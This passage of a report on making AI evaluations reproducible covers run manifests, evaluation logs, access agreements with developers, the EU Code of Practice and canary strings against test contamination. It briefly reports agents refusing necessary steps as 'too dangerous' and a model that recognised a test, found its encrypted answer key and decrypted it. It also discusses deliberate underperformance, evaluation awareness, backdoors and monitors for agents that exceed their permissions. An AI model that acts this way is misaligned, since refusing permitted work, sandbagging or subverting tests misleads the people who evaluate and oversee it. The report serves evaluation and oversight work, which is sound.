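tools: bash 5.2, python 3.12.4
container image:                 sha256: b41d77e2...
limits per item: 10 commands, 400,000 tokens, 20 minutes
attempts per item: 1
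reconnections: up to 3, clock keeps running

SCORING
rubrics: rubrics.jsonl           sha256: e80a2b96...
judge: judge-2-2026-05-11        temperature: 0
judge prompt: judge.txt          sha256: 03fbc5d4...
human check: human_marks.csv     sha256: a92e6610...

RESULTS
task and judge log: final.eval   sha256: 6de41f7b...
outcomes: 61 pass, 33 fail, 4 refused, 2 crashed
counting rule: refusals and crashes count as failures
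excluded items: none
excluded runs:
  2026-09-12  stopped at item 40, wrong container image
  2026-09-13  finished, but judge prompt lacked the rubrics
analysis: score.py               commit: 9f3c2e7
output: 61 of 100; 56 after experts overturned 5 passes
```

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file's contents. With SHA-256, a common method, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. If a checker computes the hash of items.jsonl and it matches the value in the manifest, they can be confident that the file is the one the institute listed. If the files must stay confidential, the institute may still be able to release some or all of the manifest.

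The bundle has its own version number because evaluators find mistakes after publication. Batzner and colleagues never alter a record once their database has accepted it, and handle errors through explicit corrections and retractions. Evaluators would do well to treat bundles the same way. If the institute quietly replaced a file, two checkers could reach different results from what they believed was the same bundle.

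### What Inspect records automatically

Software can generate most of this manifest automatically. Inspect is an open-source evaluation framework from Britain's AI Security Institute, and METR has moved its tests to it. The evaluator writes a short program that specifies the items, the harness logic and the scoring method. Inspect then sends the prompts to the model, runs the tools, scores the outputs and writes an evaluation log.

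The Inspect log begins with the run settings: the task and its version, the model's name, the generation settings, the limits, the code commit and the versions of the main software packages. For each attempt, it then stores the messages, tool calls, final answer, score, token count and any error. If the judge model runs through Inspect, its prompts and replies go into the same file. Dubois and colleagues recommend frameworks like Inspect because their logs are already structured, so a researcher can, for example, pick out all the incomplete runs with one line of code. Batzner and colleagues offer a program that converts Inspect logs to their shared format.

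Inspect can record only what passes through it. If the evaluator leaves the temperature unset, the log shows that no value was set but not which default the provider applied. Inspect also cannot record the filters on the developer's servers or the precision at which the model runs. If the evaluator requested a model by a general name such as "latest", the log may not show which snapshot produced the answers. The evaluator also has to add the reasons for excluding a run, any corrections by human markers, and the hash of the container image if the set-up file gives only a name. These additions might take an hour for a simple test, which is little compared with the cost of the run.

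### Where the guidance leaves gaps

The International Network asks for more of the files than OpenAI does, while OpenAI asks for more information about the budget.

| Item | International Network | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot and provider | Both, with any known serving details | The model, with no mention of the provider |
| Safeguards | On or off, with a reason | The safeguards in the tested system |
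| Sampling and reasoning | Temperature, related settings and reasoning effort | Reasoning setting |
| Prompts, harness and tools | Prompt templates and settings; refers readers elsewhere for agents | Harness and tool access |
| Budget | Trials per item | Turns, tokens, retries, time and cost |
| Task version and code | Version number and code commit | Enough detail to understand the tasks |
| Container image | No request | No request |
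| Judge model | Judge logs and a check against human marks | No request |
| Full logs | Keep task and judge logs | No request |
| Exclusions | Purpose of each run and discarded settings | Cases such as reward hacking and their effect on the score |
| Analysis code | No request | No request |

The NIST draft is broader than the International Network's document in one respect, because its third part covers analysing and reporting results. According to DCOD's *Agents IA* (2026), a French-language news article, the draft stresses documenting inference settings such as temperature and reasoning effort. The article also describes a fixed budget of 500,000 weighted tokens for an agent's input and output, so that one system can't beat another just by using more computing power. A second team would need to know the weights as well as the total, because the same budget allows a longer run if input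 tokens count for less.

All this guidance is voluntary, and each document has a large exception. OpenAI's list applies "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns", but it doesn't specify who decides what counts as a concern. The International Network tells evaluators to retain full logs but doesn't tell them to share the logs. Its guidance also excludes tests of agents and safeguards, for which outsiders most need container images and transcripts, although many of its practices apply to agents too. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can choose to sign, is firmer. As the International Network notes, it requires model evaluations to demonstrate reproducibility.

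The International Network does not say which items an evaluator with little money should prioritize. It would be sensible to start with those that nobody can recreate later: the full logs, the snapshot's name, the code commit and the list of excluded runs. Analysis code can come later, since another team can write new code from the logs in a day or two.

### Evidence that summary scores are not enough

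Dubois and colleagues, who include staff of the British and American institutes and METR, wrote a practical guide to reading logs and illustrated it with Cybench, a set of 40 computer security challenges. The agents made ten attempts at each challenge, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, but scored lower than the researchers expected. The researchers read some of the transcripts and found agents that called necessary steps "too dangerous" or gave up halfway, so the low scores were partly due to unwillingness rather than inability.

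The researchers then tried to find all such cases automatically. A search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" missed refusals in other wording, so they had a language model sort the transcripts using four categories of refusal. Its labels matched those of a human researcher in 99.0% of cases. The researchers write that GPT-5 did the sorting, but their next sentence gives results for Sonnet 4, so it is unclear which model achieved this. A manifest would have settled the question. They also don't report how much the refusals lowered the Cybench score. The guide is good evidence that a low score can be misleading, but it doesn't show how often or how badly.

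Kirgis and colleagues read hundreds of agent logs, then studied τ-Bench Airline in detail and found faults in 25 of its 50 tasks. This version of the τ-bench customer service test requires agents to follow an airline's policy. Nine tasks had answer keys that contradicted the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. To find these faults, the researchers looked for tasks on which fewer than 5% of attempts succeeded, or on which stronger models did relatively worse, and used them to write instructions for two judge models. The judges read the full logs and decided whether each answer should have passed, and the researchers checked every question by hand.

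Across 13 models, agents passed an average of 20.8% of all 50 tasks five times out of five, and 40.0% of the 25 sound ones. The average agent therefore reliably passed about 10.4 of the original tasks and 10 of the remaining ones. Removing the faulty tasks roughly doubled the score because agents had gained almost nothing from them, as one would expect if those tasks were nearly impossible to pass. But the search began with tasks that agents failed, and removing failed tasks will raise any score. The corrected figure therefore depends on the accuracy of the manual check of each task, and anyone who wants to dispute it needs the logs and the list of exclusions. After finishing their analysis, Kirgis and colleagues discovered that another team had separately reported many of the same faults, which is reassuring.

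The logs also showed a difference between Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo, which had roughly equal overall scores. On 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pushes the agent to break company policy, and GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. Thirteen tasks is a small sample, but an airline would certainly want to know about a difference that large.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that even better tests would not make log analysis unnecessary, because nobody can foresee every shortcut an agent will find. The faults in such a widely used test support them. A more practical objection is that the language models reading the logs also make mistakes, and that the money spent on reading million-token transcripts could pay for more test items. Kirgis and colleagues respond that recognising a behaviour in a transcript is easier than carrying out the task, and that reading a few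 logs closely is more informative than extra runs. The first point seems right for obvious behaviour such as refusals. The second surely depends on the test, because if the logs turn out to be clean, the money would have been better spent on more items.

Few public results come with enough detail for anyone to attempt a re-run. For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 52 papers and interviewed people who produce or use evaluations, then used the findings to define a standard set of reporting fields. They applied the fields to about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 tests. Of the 50,461 combinations of model, test and measure in these results, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed for a re-run. The maximum answer length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. For tests of agents, the fields for the evaluation's plan and limits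 were always empty.

For 180 pairs of a model and a test, both the developer and a third party had reported results, and third parties had filled in an average of 16.6% of the basic fields, compared with 0.0% for developers. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the survey's 5% threshold. Some of those differences may be due to chance, because Reuel and colleagues use the same threshold for all tests, even those with few items.

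The survey covers only what was made public, which is less than what evaluators know. Much of its data comes from leaderboards and automatic conversion, so a blank temperature field may mean that the evaluator recorded the temperature but the leaderboard didn't show it. Batzner and colleagues, whose database supplied the results, found that the provider was missing or marked unknown in 98% of rows. When each of 31 reporting formats was given equal weight, the figure was 73%, which suggests that a few large sources with poor records account for much of the problem. It might be fairly easy to fix, since changing a handful of leaderboards would fill in many rows.

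### Trying out the bundle on a second team

An evaluator can't judge whether its own bundle is complete, because its staff fill the gaps from memory without noticing. The best test is to give the bundle to people who didn't work on the evaluation and ask them to run a sample of the evaluation with no other help. They should write down every question they wanted to ask.

For the invented test, two engineers from another team could start with a clean computer. They compute the hashes and compare them with the manifest. Next they run the analysis code on the stored log, and the result must be exactly 61. They then run ten items on the same snapshot, chosen to include passes, failures, a refusal and one of the items that crashed. This checks whether the software starts, the tools work and the judge receives the right rubric. Ten items are far too few to confirm the score, given how much results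 vary between runs.

The engineers might ask whether the twenty-minute limit includes the time the model spends reasoning, which account the practice machine needs, or why the harness downloads a file from an address that no longer works. If the answer was in the bundle but hard to find, the institute should improve the manifest. If the engineers had to ask the original staff, the institute has to add the answer to the bundle. The institute can accept the bundle once a new pair of engineers gets through the sample without asking anything. The final check needs a new pair because the first pair already knows the answers.

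The trial should take place while the developer still offers the snapshot and the original staff still remember what they did. It might take a few days of work and cost a tenth as much in computing as the original run. That seems modest for a result that may decide whether a developer releases a model. For a minor test it could be too much, but re-running the analysis code alone would still catch many mistakes.

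### When the model is gone

If a model's weights are public, the evaluator can store a copy and put its hash in the manifest, so the test can be re-run for as long as someone has suitable hardware. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, the bundle can include only the model's name, and the evaluator can't re-run the test after the developer retires the snapshot. A second team can still re-score the stored answers, check the arithmetic and look for cheating in the transcripts. It can also run the test on a newer model, but the result will apply only to that model. The evaluation agreement is therefore the place to set how long the snapshot stays available.

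An altered model is harder to detect than a withdrawn one, because the snapshot's name may stay the same and outsiders can't compute a hash of weights they don't have. The International Network advises evaluators to compare early results with scores published by the developer or others and to investigate any large discrepancy. An evaluator could also store the answers to a few dozen prompts and send the same prompts again before a re-run. A big shift in the answers would suggest that the model had changed, but similar answers wouldn't prove that it was the same.

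Other parts of a test can disappear in the same way, including the judge model and the model that plays the customer in a test like τ-Bench. If agents used the live internet, the websites will have changed by the time someone reruns the test, and some may contain the answers. Evaluators can reduce this problem by saving the pages the agents visited, though a new agent may well visit different ones.

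The bundle also can't contain material the evaluator never received, such as the model's reasoning traces. Without them, a checker may be unable to tell a genuine failure from deliberate underperformance. OpenAI has let METR and Apollo Research examine reasoning traces in evaluations since GPT-5. If a developer withholds the traces and later deletes its own copies, nobody will be able to investigate this, even if the evaluator carefully kept everything else.

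## What access and records to ask for in the agreement

A reproducibility bundle can contain only what the developer lets the evaluator see and keep, so evaluators have to ask for access and records before testing starts. By launch week, the developer has little reason to reopen the contract, and some of the information may no longer exist.

### Terms that make a repeat possible

The agreement should name the snapshot and require the developer to leave it unchanged until the test ends. For the invented 100-item network test, the agreement would name "example-4-2026-08-30", not "Example 4". Otherwise the first 50 items might run on one version and the rest on another, and the 61% score would not apply to either version. The drawback is that the developer may keep training the model during the test and release a later version. The evaluator can ask for a list of the differences and a few days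 with the release version, enough to re-run a sample.

The serving configuration can change even if the snapshot doesn't, so the evaluator also needs notice of those changes. The developer could give notice without explaining the changes by attaching an identifier to every answer and changing the identifier whenever it alters the number format, the filters or the default reasoning effort. If the log shows a new identifier from item 70 onwards, the evaluator can rerun the last 31 items.

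Another team may want to repeat the test months later. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes stable access, meaning access to the same model after newer versions have replaced it, as important for replication. A developer that objects to keeping the model running on expensive chips could archive the weights, which costs little, and load them on request. The agreement might reasonably require the developer to store the weights for a year after publication and provide five days' use at a month's notice. This right should extend to another qualified team, because an evaluator that repeats its own test may repeat its mistakes.

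If the claim is about what a model can do, the agreement should specify a helpful-only variant with the filters on prompts and answers switched off. In the network test, the model might have passed up to 4 more times if it had not refused 4 times. The helpful-only variant needs its own snapshot name because it is trained differently, which may affect its score in ways unrelated to refusals. If the claim is about how well the safeguards work, the evaluator needs the protected version as well.

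The agreement should ask for the raw reasoning traces, the text a model writes while it works on a problem, because some developers show users only a summary. It should also settle whether the evaluator can store the traces or only read them on the developer's computers. Reading them is enough to write a report, but someone checking the report later can't examine traces that the evaluator couldn't keep.

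Access to token probabilities can greatly reduce the number of samples an evaluator needs. Suppose a model picks the right letter on a multiple-choice question 70% of the time. An evaluator who draws 20 answers gets an estimate with a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 20), or about 10 percentage points. An evaluator who can see the token probabilities reads the 70% from a single query. The benefit is larger for rare answers. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, 1,000 samples will miss it about 90% of the time, but the evaluator can calculate the probability of a specific wording by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. But if the model reasons before answering, the answer's probabilities apply only to that line of reasoning, and an agent can reach its goal through far too many different transcripts for an evaluator to add up their probabilities.

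Rate limits, which cap how much an evaluator can send and receive per minute, can lower a score. In the network test, each attempt may use 400,000 tokens and lasts at most twenty minutes. Suppose the developer allows 50,000 tokens per minute and the institute runs ten attempts at once. Each attempt then gets 5,000 tokens per minute, so it runs out of time after 100,000 tokens, a quarter of what it may use. Five full runs of the test could use 200 million tokens, which would take almost three days at that rate. The agreement should therefore set limits high enough for the planned runs and at least one complete repeat.

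Evaluators also need time to find and fix their own mistakes. Charnock and colleagues report that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or re-run failed ones, and that outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. SecureBio had four days with GPT-6 Astra. The access period should start when the evaluator's first query works, because lost passwords and broken connections can easily use up two days of a short test.

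The evaluator needs the right to keep its logs. Confidentiality agreements commonly require the recipient to return or destroy confidential material when the work ends, and under terms like OpenAI's that material can include the model's answers. The evaluator should ask for a stated retention period that covers publication, corrections and the repeat evaluation. If it must eventually delete the logs, it should keep their hashes so it can verify any copy the developer later produces.

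| Ask for | A possible term | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed snapshot | Exact name; no changes during the test; list of differences from the released version | Different items run on different models |
| Notice of serving changes | A configuration identifier with every answer | A new filter looks like a weaker model |
| Repeat access | Weights stored for a year; five days' use at a month's notice, for any qualified team | Nobody can re-run the test |
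| Safeguards off | Helpful-only variant, with filters disabled | Refusals look like inability |
| Reasoning traces | Raw traces, with the right to store them | Deliberate underperformance looks like failure |
| Token probabilities | At least those of the possible answers | Rare answers go unnoticed |
| Rate limits and budget | Enough for all planned runs and one repeat | Slow service lowers the score |
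| Time | 20 business days from the first working query | Faulty runs stay in the results |
| Logs | Full logs for three years; hashes indefinitely | Nobody can re-score the answers |
| Disclosure of access | The right to publish a description of the access received | Readers can't tell what the test could have missed |

An evaluator with little bargaining power won't get all of this. The snapshot's name and the right to keep logs are probably the best things to insist on, because they require almost nothing from the developer and make re-scoring possible even if the developer refuses every other request.

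### What each level of access can miss

Charnock and colleagues divide access into three dimensions: access to the model, information about it, and time. They based their scheme on published evaluation reports, existing standards, research on models with public weights, and discussions with experts.

Access to the model ranges from black-box to white-box. With black-box access, the evaluator sends prompts and reads the outputs, sometimes including reasoning traces. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as token probabilities, and lets the evaluator fine-tune the model (train it further on their own examples). With white-box access, the evaluator can study and change the activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes text) and use the gradients, which show how small changes in those numbers would affect the output.

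The paper describes minimal, substantial and comprehensive disclosure of training data, the deployed system's set-up, the developer's own evaluations and its safeguards. For internal evaluations, for example, the minimum is an assertion about the results, such as the assurance OpenAI once gave METR that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's own. Substantial disclosure adds the methods and sample sizes, and comprehensive disclosure adds the full reports and transcripts.

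The paper combines the three dimensions into Access Levels 1 to 3, or AL1 to AL3.

| Level | Main access | Errors that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box queries, helpful-only variant, reasoning traces, system prompt; at least 20 business days | Abilities that the evaluator's prompts don't bring out; backdoors; some ways around safeguards |
| AL2 | AL1 plus fine-tuning, control of sampling, token probabilities and filter responses; at least 20 business days | Behaviour that shows up only when someone inspects or alters the internals; mistakes visible only in the developer's full reports |
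| AL3 | AL2 plus activations, gradients, full internal reports and details of the training data; more than 20 business days | Mistakes in the evaluator's own test; failures in how the company uses and supervises the model |

A backdoor is a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour. If the trigger is an unusual phrase, an evaluator with AL1 access could send a million ordinary prompts without setting it off. A model may also withhold knowledge in a black-box test, so that its score understates its ability. An evaluator with AL2 access can check for this by fine-tuning the model. Suppose a model scores 20% on a chemistry test, then 80% after the evaluator trains it on a few dozen correct answers to unrelated chemistry questions. The model probably had the knowledge already, because so few examples could hardly have taught it the missing chemistry.

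The case for AL3 is that attacks on a model's internals have uncovered dangerous abilities that prompting missed. That evidence comes from models with public weights. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model, so the benefit for closed models remains an extrapolation. It is plausible because closed models are built in much the same way.

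Apollo Research (2026) bases another argument for white-box access on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour. If a model behaves well only because it recognises the test, repeating the test will reproduce the misleading result. White-box access might let evaluators find internal signs of that recognition.

Even full access to the finished model does not show evaluators what happened earlier in development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked another company's systems, because the problem arose much earlier. Apollo has an interest in this argument, since it is preparing to work as an embedded evaluator. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, whose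 lead author also led the access paper, recommends continuous assessment of how developers monitor their internal agents and limit those agents' permissions.

The labels are imprecise. The paper assigns at least 20 business days to both AL1 and AL2, yet describes AL1 as leaving too little time to re-run tests. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) borrows the levels but places raw reasoning traces and system prompts in AL2, not AL1. A contract that promises "AL1 access" could therefore mean two different things, so the parties should list each item instead.

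### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains some of these terms. Its safety chapter commits developers to evaluations with "high scientific and technical rigour", and Appendix 3.1 requires these evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and "reproducibility". The appendix doesn't list the records that a second team needs or specify how closely a repeat must match the original results.

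Under Appendix 3.4, evaluation teams must receive "adequate access to the model", including, "as appropriate", activations, gradients, token scores, reasoning traces and the version with the fewest safeguards. Their computing budget must allow for "re-runs". The appendix also gives an example of how much time to allow: "at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks". Charnock and colleagues sometimes call this a requirement, which seems too strong because the sentence begins "For example".

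Appendix 3.5 extends these terms to independent external evaluators. Developers must give them "adequate access, information, time, and other resources" and may not store or analyse the test's inputs and outputs without permission. A developer can go without external evaluators if its model is similar to, or safer than, one already assessed, or if the developer searched early and failed to appoint anyone qualified. In the second case, it must account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

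For models already on the market, the Code also requires developers to give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators "adequate free access." Developers must not retaliate against evaluators who follow rules such as not disrupting the service. These evaluators may normally publish within 30 business days of telling the developer what they found.

Developers must also send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, with "at least five, random samples of inputs and outputs" from each relevant evaluation. Five transcripts show little about how accurate the scoring was. If 5 of the network test's 100 transcripts were scored incorrectly, a random sample of five has about a 23% chance of including at least one of them. The AI Office can ask for a larger sample, but the Code doesn't give other checkers that right.

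The safety chapter commits only the developers that sign it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the Code "a voluntary tool" for complying with the EU's AI Act. The Act's duties apply whether or not a developer signs, and signing "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". The chapter applies only to what the European Commission calls "the small number of providers of the most advanced models", whose models the Act classes as posing systemic risk. Even these providers don't have to meet Appendix 3 in the quick automated checks they run during development.

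The main uncertainty is what "adequate" and "appropriate" mean. Charnock and colleagues propose that AL1 matches what the Code calls best practice, AL2 the state of the art, and AL3 more innovative methods. They acknowledge that the Code is open to interpretation and that they based their levels on public information about current practice. Appendix 3 also sets no period for repeating a test after release and doesn't require the developer to keep the tested snapshot. An evaluator that relies on the Code should therefore add a retest period and a snapshot requirement to its own agreement.

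### Agreements with governments and private evaluators

The American institute, called CAISI as of May 2026, has agreements with at least five developers. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, it announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

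According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI can test models before and after release, sometimes in classified environments, and staff from other agencies may take part. Developers frequently provide versions with reduced or no safeguards. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The announcement doesn't reproduce the contracts, so readers can't tell whether the contracts guarantee a fixed snapshot, repeat access or the right to keep logs.

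Britain's AISI relies on voluntary cooperation, which has given it considerable access. Hurel and colleagues count 30 models that it assessed between 2023 and 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic have given both AISI and its American counterpart several versions of their safeguards, along with known weaknesses and the scores their filters assign to prompts. These materials are at or close to AL2. But a developer that cooperates voluntarily can offer less next time. AISI has published accounts of what it asks developers for, but these are not the agreements themselves.

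Nonprofits and companies that evaluate models usually negotiate a contract with each developer. OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts, which show the confidentiality terms but not a complete agreement. With standard terms, evaluators with less bargaining power would not have to negotiate each point separately. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, is one attempt to set such terms. It calls for "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". Like the Code's wording, this leaves room for disagreement about what is sufficient.

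More than 100 people have signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that asks all leading developers to admit evaluators. The evaluators should not have other significant business with the developers or accept payment that depends on their findings. They should also disclose the nature of their access and the terms of the evaluation, which would let readers compare contracts they can't see. In a document released at the White House, six technology companies have since made a pledge, also voluntary, to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", NPR reports.

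### Why developers limit access

Developers have good reasons for refusing some requests. Hurel and colleagues wrote their report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security research institute, with support from Google. They consulted 39 experts, including evaluators and staff at leading developers, and identified seven security risks. Someone might steal the model, reconstruct its abilities, tamper with it or learn to bypass its safeguards. An evaluator might expose material by accident, have its login details stolen, or keep access after the work ends.

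Some of these risks come from requests that seem harmless. Charnock and colleagues note that token probabilities can reveal a model's size and architecture. For example, a model's last step might multiply a list of 8,000 numbers by a fixed table to produce scores for 100,000 possible tokens. The scores can then vary in at most 8,000 independent ways, however many prompts someone sends, so a person who collects enough complete sets of scores can work out the length of the list. But an evaluator running a multiple-choice test needs only the probabilities of the four answer letters, which reveal far less, so the developer can provide only those.

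Evaluators who work for several developers might also unintentionally carry technical knowledge from one to another. Access costs money too, because staff have to set up accounts, answer questions and supervise visitors, and a longer test may delay a release. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) adds that a full replication takes substantial time and computing power, and that assessors more often repeat only the results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a decision threshold. This seems a sensible compromise for a contract. If a developer must add safeguards when a model scores 80% on a test, the evaluator should be able to repeat the test if the model scores 78%, but may not need to if it scores 5%.

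RUSI's proposed controls follow established security principles. Evaluators should receive only the access their task requires, for a limited time, and hold as little data as possible. Everyone should plan as if an intruder will get in. RUSI's report assigns each control to the developer, the evaluator or both. The Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to show they can protect sensitive material before they receive it. Charnock and colleagues suggest accounts that expire automatically, records of who opened which file, and rooms on the developer's premises for reading sensitive documents. White-box tools can run through an interface on the developer's servers, so the weights never leave those servers.

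Two of RUSI's principles, limiting how long access lasts and holding little data, conflict with reproduction, which needs a later repeat and full logs. To meet both needs, the developer can close every account when the test ends and open new ones for the repeat. The evaluator can encrypt the logs, store them offline and name the two or three people who can open them. A developer worried about stolen logs should be able to set the storage standard, but not to use security as a reason for deleting the only evidence behind a published score.

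Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer AL2 now without significant security risk. They rely mostly on safeguards used in other industries and don't estimate the cost, so their argument is stronger on whether developers can provide the access than on whether they would find it worthwhile. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators also have secrets to protect, such as held-out test sets. Secure enclaves, which are sealed computing environments, may eventually protect both parties.

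### Turning access into evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make evaluation results useful now that key companies have promised to let evaluators in. The distinction in its title matters when negotiating an agreement. If an embedded evaluator spends a month inside a company, looks at whatever staff suggest, keeps no records and reports no serious concerns, readers have to take the evaluator's word for it. They learn more from a four-day black-box test with a named snapshot, full logs and a stated pass mark, because they can check it.

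The agreement can state the safety claim that the evaluation will test. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that embedded evaluators try to verify or falsify the developer's specific safety claims. A developer might claim, for example, that its monitoring system flags at least 95% of attempts by its agents to exceed their permissions. The agreement could let the evaluator stage 200 such attempts without warning the monitoring team, and specify that fewer than 180 flags would contradict the claim. If the true rate were 95%, a result that low would occur less than 1% of the time. The evaluator can then ask for what the test requires: permission to stage the attempts, the monitoring system's log and the version of the system in use.

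The claim should also describe the conditions of the test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it is "very difficult" to make results informative outside the settings evaluators tested. If all 200 staged attempts involve deleting files, the result won't show whether the monitor detects an agent that copies files.

Apollo warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack resources or if the company gives their findings little weight in its decisions. The agreement can address this by naming who will receive the result and which decision depends on it. In the monitoring example, the developer might promise not to expand its agents' permissions until that person has answered the evaluator's findings in writing.

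## Keeping test questions and canary strings from leaking

To test a model on a developer's servers, an evaluator has to send its questions to the company that will train the next model. Suppose a model's published score on the invented 100-item network test was 61%, but 20 of the items had leaked into its training data this way and it passed all 20. It would have passed 41 of the other 80, so its score on items it had never seen would be 51%.

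An evaluator can't correct for leaked test questions by subtracting a fixed number of points, because the effect on scores varies. Cheng, Chang and Wu (2025), in *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models*, distinguish leaks of the question alone from leaks of the question with its answer. They report that contamination late in training distorts scores more than early contamination, that larger models show stronger effects, and that some overlap between training and test data doesn't raise scores at all.

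### How test items escape

Test questions can leak most directly through the traffic the developer stores. A model keeps no memory between requests, so the harness resends the whole conversation every time the agent acts. If the agent runs ten commands on item 37, the developer's servers receive the router's error messages up to eleven times. The rubric goes to the judge model but not to the tested model. If another company runs the judge, that company receives the question and the answer together and isn't bound by the institute's agreement with the tested model's developer.

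Published transcripts can also leak test items, because a transcript of a successful attempt contains the question and a correct answer. Subcontractors can leak items too, including question writers, the experts who mark answers and the firms that host practice machines. An expert who pastes an item into a public chatbot to check a technical term sends it to another developer. Cheng and colleagues call leaks through ordinary use of a model "contamination after deployment".

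Code repositories are risky because the harness and the test items often sit in the same folder. If a programmer uploads the folder and deletes items.jsonl an hour later, the file remains in the version history. Copies can then spread well beyond the original site. *Gaperon* (2025), which introduces a family of French and English language models, traces question-and-answer pairs from the MMLU test to a website whose text is part of DCLM, an open collection of training data. The developers of the OLMo-2 models trained them on that collection.

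A model with internet access can find answers during the test, which also counts as contamination. In a passage reproduced in *LLM subverts evaluation* (2026), Anthropic described this happening with BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, whose answers had leaked through academic papers, blog posts and reports on code-sharing sites. In two cases, Claude Opus 4.6 instead guessed that it was taking a test, worked out which one, then found the encrypted answer key and decrypted it. Encrypting the answers therefore protects them only if the decryption key isn't online too. Internet access can also leak questions, because a model that searches for a question's text sends it to a search engine.

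Test text can end up in a model's training data even if nobody leaked it. HellaSwag asks models to choose how a passage continues, and some of its passages come from WikiHow, a public website. A model may have been trained on those passages before the test existed. *Gaperon* reports that OLMo-2-1B scored 4.3 points higher on HellaSwag questions with exact matches in its training data.

### What a canary string does

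Researchers pioneered canary strings, random strings that mark test files for filtering, in 2022 with BIG-bench (Beyond the Imitation Game), a collection of language tasks. According to the online essay *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, the benchmark's task files and discussions of it were supposed to contain a specific hexadecimal string. Many later test makers included the BIG-bench string in their own canaries so that developers who had never heard of their tests would still filter them out.

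Before training, the developer searches every document for the canary string and discards any document that contains it. This needs no special equipment. The developer also doesn't have to know the questions, so an evaluator with a held-out set can ask every developer to filter out the network test without showing any of them item 37.

The alternative is to search for the questions themselves. *FLUX* (2026), a paper on preparing training data, compared about 62 million documents with nine public tests, looking for long runs of words that matched exactly or nearly so. The search found 243 documents containing material from 517 test items, mostly from MMLU, and the researchers removed those documents before training. This method catches copied questions even without a canary. It can't find questions from a test the developer doesn't have, and it will probably miss a question that someone has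 translated or thoroughly reworded.

### Testing whether a model has learned a canary

Canary strings can also provide evidence of what a model has learned. Suppose the institute puts the same 32 random hexadecimal digits into every file of the network test. A model that has never seen the string cannot predict it, so it should give each digit a probability of about 1/16. The natural logarithm of the whole string's probability is then about 32 × ln(1/16), or −89. A model that had memorised the string might give each digit a probability of 0.9, which would make the logarithm about −3.

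Models find some random strings slightly more likely than others, so the institute needs a comparison. It generates K decoys, which are random strings of the same form, puts each one after the same introductory words, and records the log probability that the model gives it. It does the same with the true string and calculates:

p = (1 + number of decoys that score at least as high as the true string) / (K + 1)

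If the model wasn't trained on the true string, that string is one more random string and is equally likely to take any of the K + 1 places in the ranking. With 999 decoys, p is 0.001 if none scores at least as high as the true string and 0.004 if three do. With only 99 decoys, p can't fall below 0.01, however thoroughly the model has memorized the string.

The decoys must come from the same generator as the true string. Many programs produce random strings as version 4 UUIDs, a standard format with 32 hexadecimal digits, the thirteenth of which is always 4. If the decoys had random digits in that position, the model might prefer the true string just because its format was right. The institute also needs to account for the number of tests it runs. If it tests 20 clean models and treats any p-value of 0.05 or less as a detection, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. With a threshold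 of 0.001, the chance is about 2%.

This test requires the model's probabilities for text that the evaluator supplies, and some developers don't provide those probabilities. The institute could instead give the model the first 16 digits and ask for the rest. The chance of guessing them is about one in 18 billion billion. Web search has to be off, because otherwise the model could look the string up. This version reveals half the true string to the developer, whereas the ranking test hides the true string among 999 others.

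*AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate in hiring, lending and medical triage, uses a simpler check. Its software scans transcripts submitted to its leaderboard for the exact 28-character canary, then for anything within about four single-character edits of it. It raised no false alarms on 528 strings of clean text. The paper estimates the chance of the canary appearing by accident at a given position as 16⁻²⁸, which is too low because most of the canary consists of readable words, including the test's name, and only the last six characters look random. A model that guessed the words and invented six hexadecimal digits would get at least two of the digits right about 5% of the time, which is enough for a near match, a problem that a longer random part would fix.

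A positive canary test shows that the string was in the model's training data or in its context, the text it was given during the test. It doesn't show that the questions were there too, that the model memorised any answers, or that its score is too high. *AgentFairBench* adds that somebody might have pasted the test's files into a prompt.

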